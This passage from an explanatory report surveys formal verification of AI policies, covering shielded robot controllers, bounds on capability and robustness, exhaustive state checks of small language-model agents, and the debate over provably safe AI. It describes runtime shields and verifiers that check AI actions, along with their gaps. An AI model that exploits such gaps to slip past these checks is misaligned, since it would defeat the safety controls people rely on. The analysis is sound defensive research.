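SmolVLA is an existing vision-language-action model. Corsi and colleagues used a version of ε-ProVe, which samples each region, so "certified" means something weaker here than in a sound proof. They aimed for at most 0.5 per cent of the certified space to be wrong, with 99.99 per cent confidence.

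With a shield active outside the certified regions, none of the policies broke a safety rule in testing, compared with violation rates of up to 2.7 per cent without it. The shield reduced the SmolVLA policy's success rate the most, from 80 to 68 per cent.

The team also ran the indoor policy on a real robot. The robot had no collisions in 18 shielded runs, but it collided in 28 per cent of unshielded runs. With only 18 shielded runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For this test, the team cut the number of samples per region from 3,500 to 100, kept the 0.5 per cent error target, and stated a confidence of 97.6 per cent. That confidence seems too high, because a region that is 0.5 per cent unsafe would pass 100 random checks about 61 per cent of the time.

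Such a module can enforce only rules about things its sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that should not stand near the edge of a table. A distance sensor cannot recognise a cup, so this rule depends on the large controller that nobody can verify.

*Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) takes a more theoretical approach. It proves that, for every policy of this kind, the sum of capability and robustness to altered images, both measured as amounts of information, cannot exceed a limit set by the task and the attacker. For current models, this limit is about 1,000 nats (a unit of information) too high, mainly because an image can carry far more information than an action made up of seven numbers. If each number has 256 possible values, the action carries at most 39 nats, so the limit does not yet usefully constrain these policies.

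Roboticists also use the word "verifier" for anything that scores behaviour, so claims that a robot policy is "verified" need careful reading. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 verifiers in this wider sense, including human judges and trained neural networks. Most of them assess how well the robot did, which may be useful for training but proves nothing about situations that nobody has scored.

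### Language models that choose actions

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to act, for example by running commands on a computer. The state is then the history of tokens so far, and the action is the text that the model writes next. With 100,000 possible tokens and a history of 1,000, there are

100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

histories. Unlike CartPole's velocities, every variable has known bounds, and the space is finite, so a program could in principle check every case. At a billion billion histories per second, this would take 10⁴⁹⁸² seconds. Nearly all of these histories are nonsense that will never occur, but nobody has a formula that picks out the rest.

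Another obstacle is that few unsafe outcomes correspond to a fixed set of outputs. The set of replies that contain a particular password is easy to define, but the set that help someone commit fraud is not, because the same email may be honest or fraudulent depending on who sends it and whether its claims are true. A command that deletes a folder may likewise be routine on one computer and disastrous on another. Developers could train a classifier to label unsafe text, but a proof would then show only that the classifier never labels the model's outputs unsafe.

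*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) avoids both obstacles by using tiny environments with clearly defined failures. Its tool describes the current state to the language model in words, reads the chosen action from the reply, and works out which states can follow. It repeats this for every new state until none remain. A program called Storm then computes the exact probability of failure.

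They tested five open models with 1.5 to about 8 billion parameters and compared them with small policies trained by reinforcement learning:

| Task | Failure | States reached by language models | Failure probability, language models | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | runs out of fuel | 6 to 11 | 0 for two models, 100% for three | 0 |
| Frozen Lake | falls into water | 4 to 17 | 0 for one model, 96–98% for four | 18% |
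| Stock market | loses all money and shares | 48 to 691 | 0 for three models, 15% for one, no result for one | 0 |

The zero on Frozen Lake shows that a policy can be proven safe without being useful. The agent must visit at least seven cells to cross the 4 × 4 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Mistral, the model that never fell into the water, could reach only four cells, so it could never get to the goal.

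This method runs the language model in every reachable state and does not analyse the network, so its running time depends on the number of states and the time per reply. The check with 691 states took 11 minutes. A small model that writes out its reasoning took more than four hours on Frozen Lake's 17 states and did not finish the stock market task within the five-hour limit.

The results hold only for the exact wording of the prompt and a fixed random seed, and the model sees only the current state. Adding memory would make the problem much larger. On Frozen Lake, a grid of 16 cells, the ice can send the agent in any of three directions after each choice, so 20 moves can produce up to 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) histories.

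### Could guarantees reach general-purpose systems?

Researchers disagree about whether formal guarantees could ever cover AI systems that do many kinds of work. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that they could, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A powerful AI system could write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and a short, trusted program could check that proof, so nobody would need to understand the AI system itself.

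David Dalrymple and colleagues developed this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not. One option is to check each proposed action before it takes effect, as a shield does. The difficulty of verification would then depend on the world model and the action, not on the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible histories.

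Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. Manganaris and colleagues see a related difficulty in robotics, where the complexity that makes learned policies useful also seems to limit how confident anyone can be in them.

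The robot experiments partly support both sides. Corsi and colleagues obtained a guarantee for a large controller that did not depend on its size, but the guarantee was probabilistic and covered only simple rules about distance and position. Ivanov and colleagues modeled only a single hallway, and their model still left out the reflections that made their car crash.

How much of the world must be modeled depends on the rule. "Never send email to an address outside this list" needs almost no world model, and an ordinary program can enforce it without verifying the language model. "Never mislead the person reading the email" would require a model of what that person knows and how they will interpret each sentence. Supporters hope that AI systems will help write such models, but people would still have to decide whether the models were accurate.
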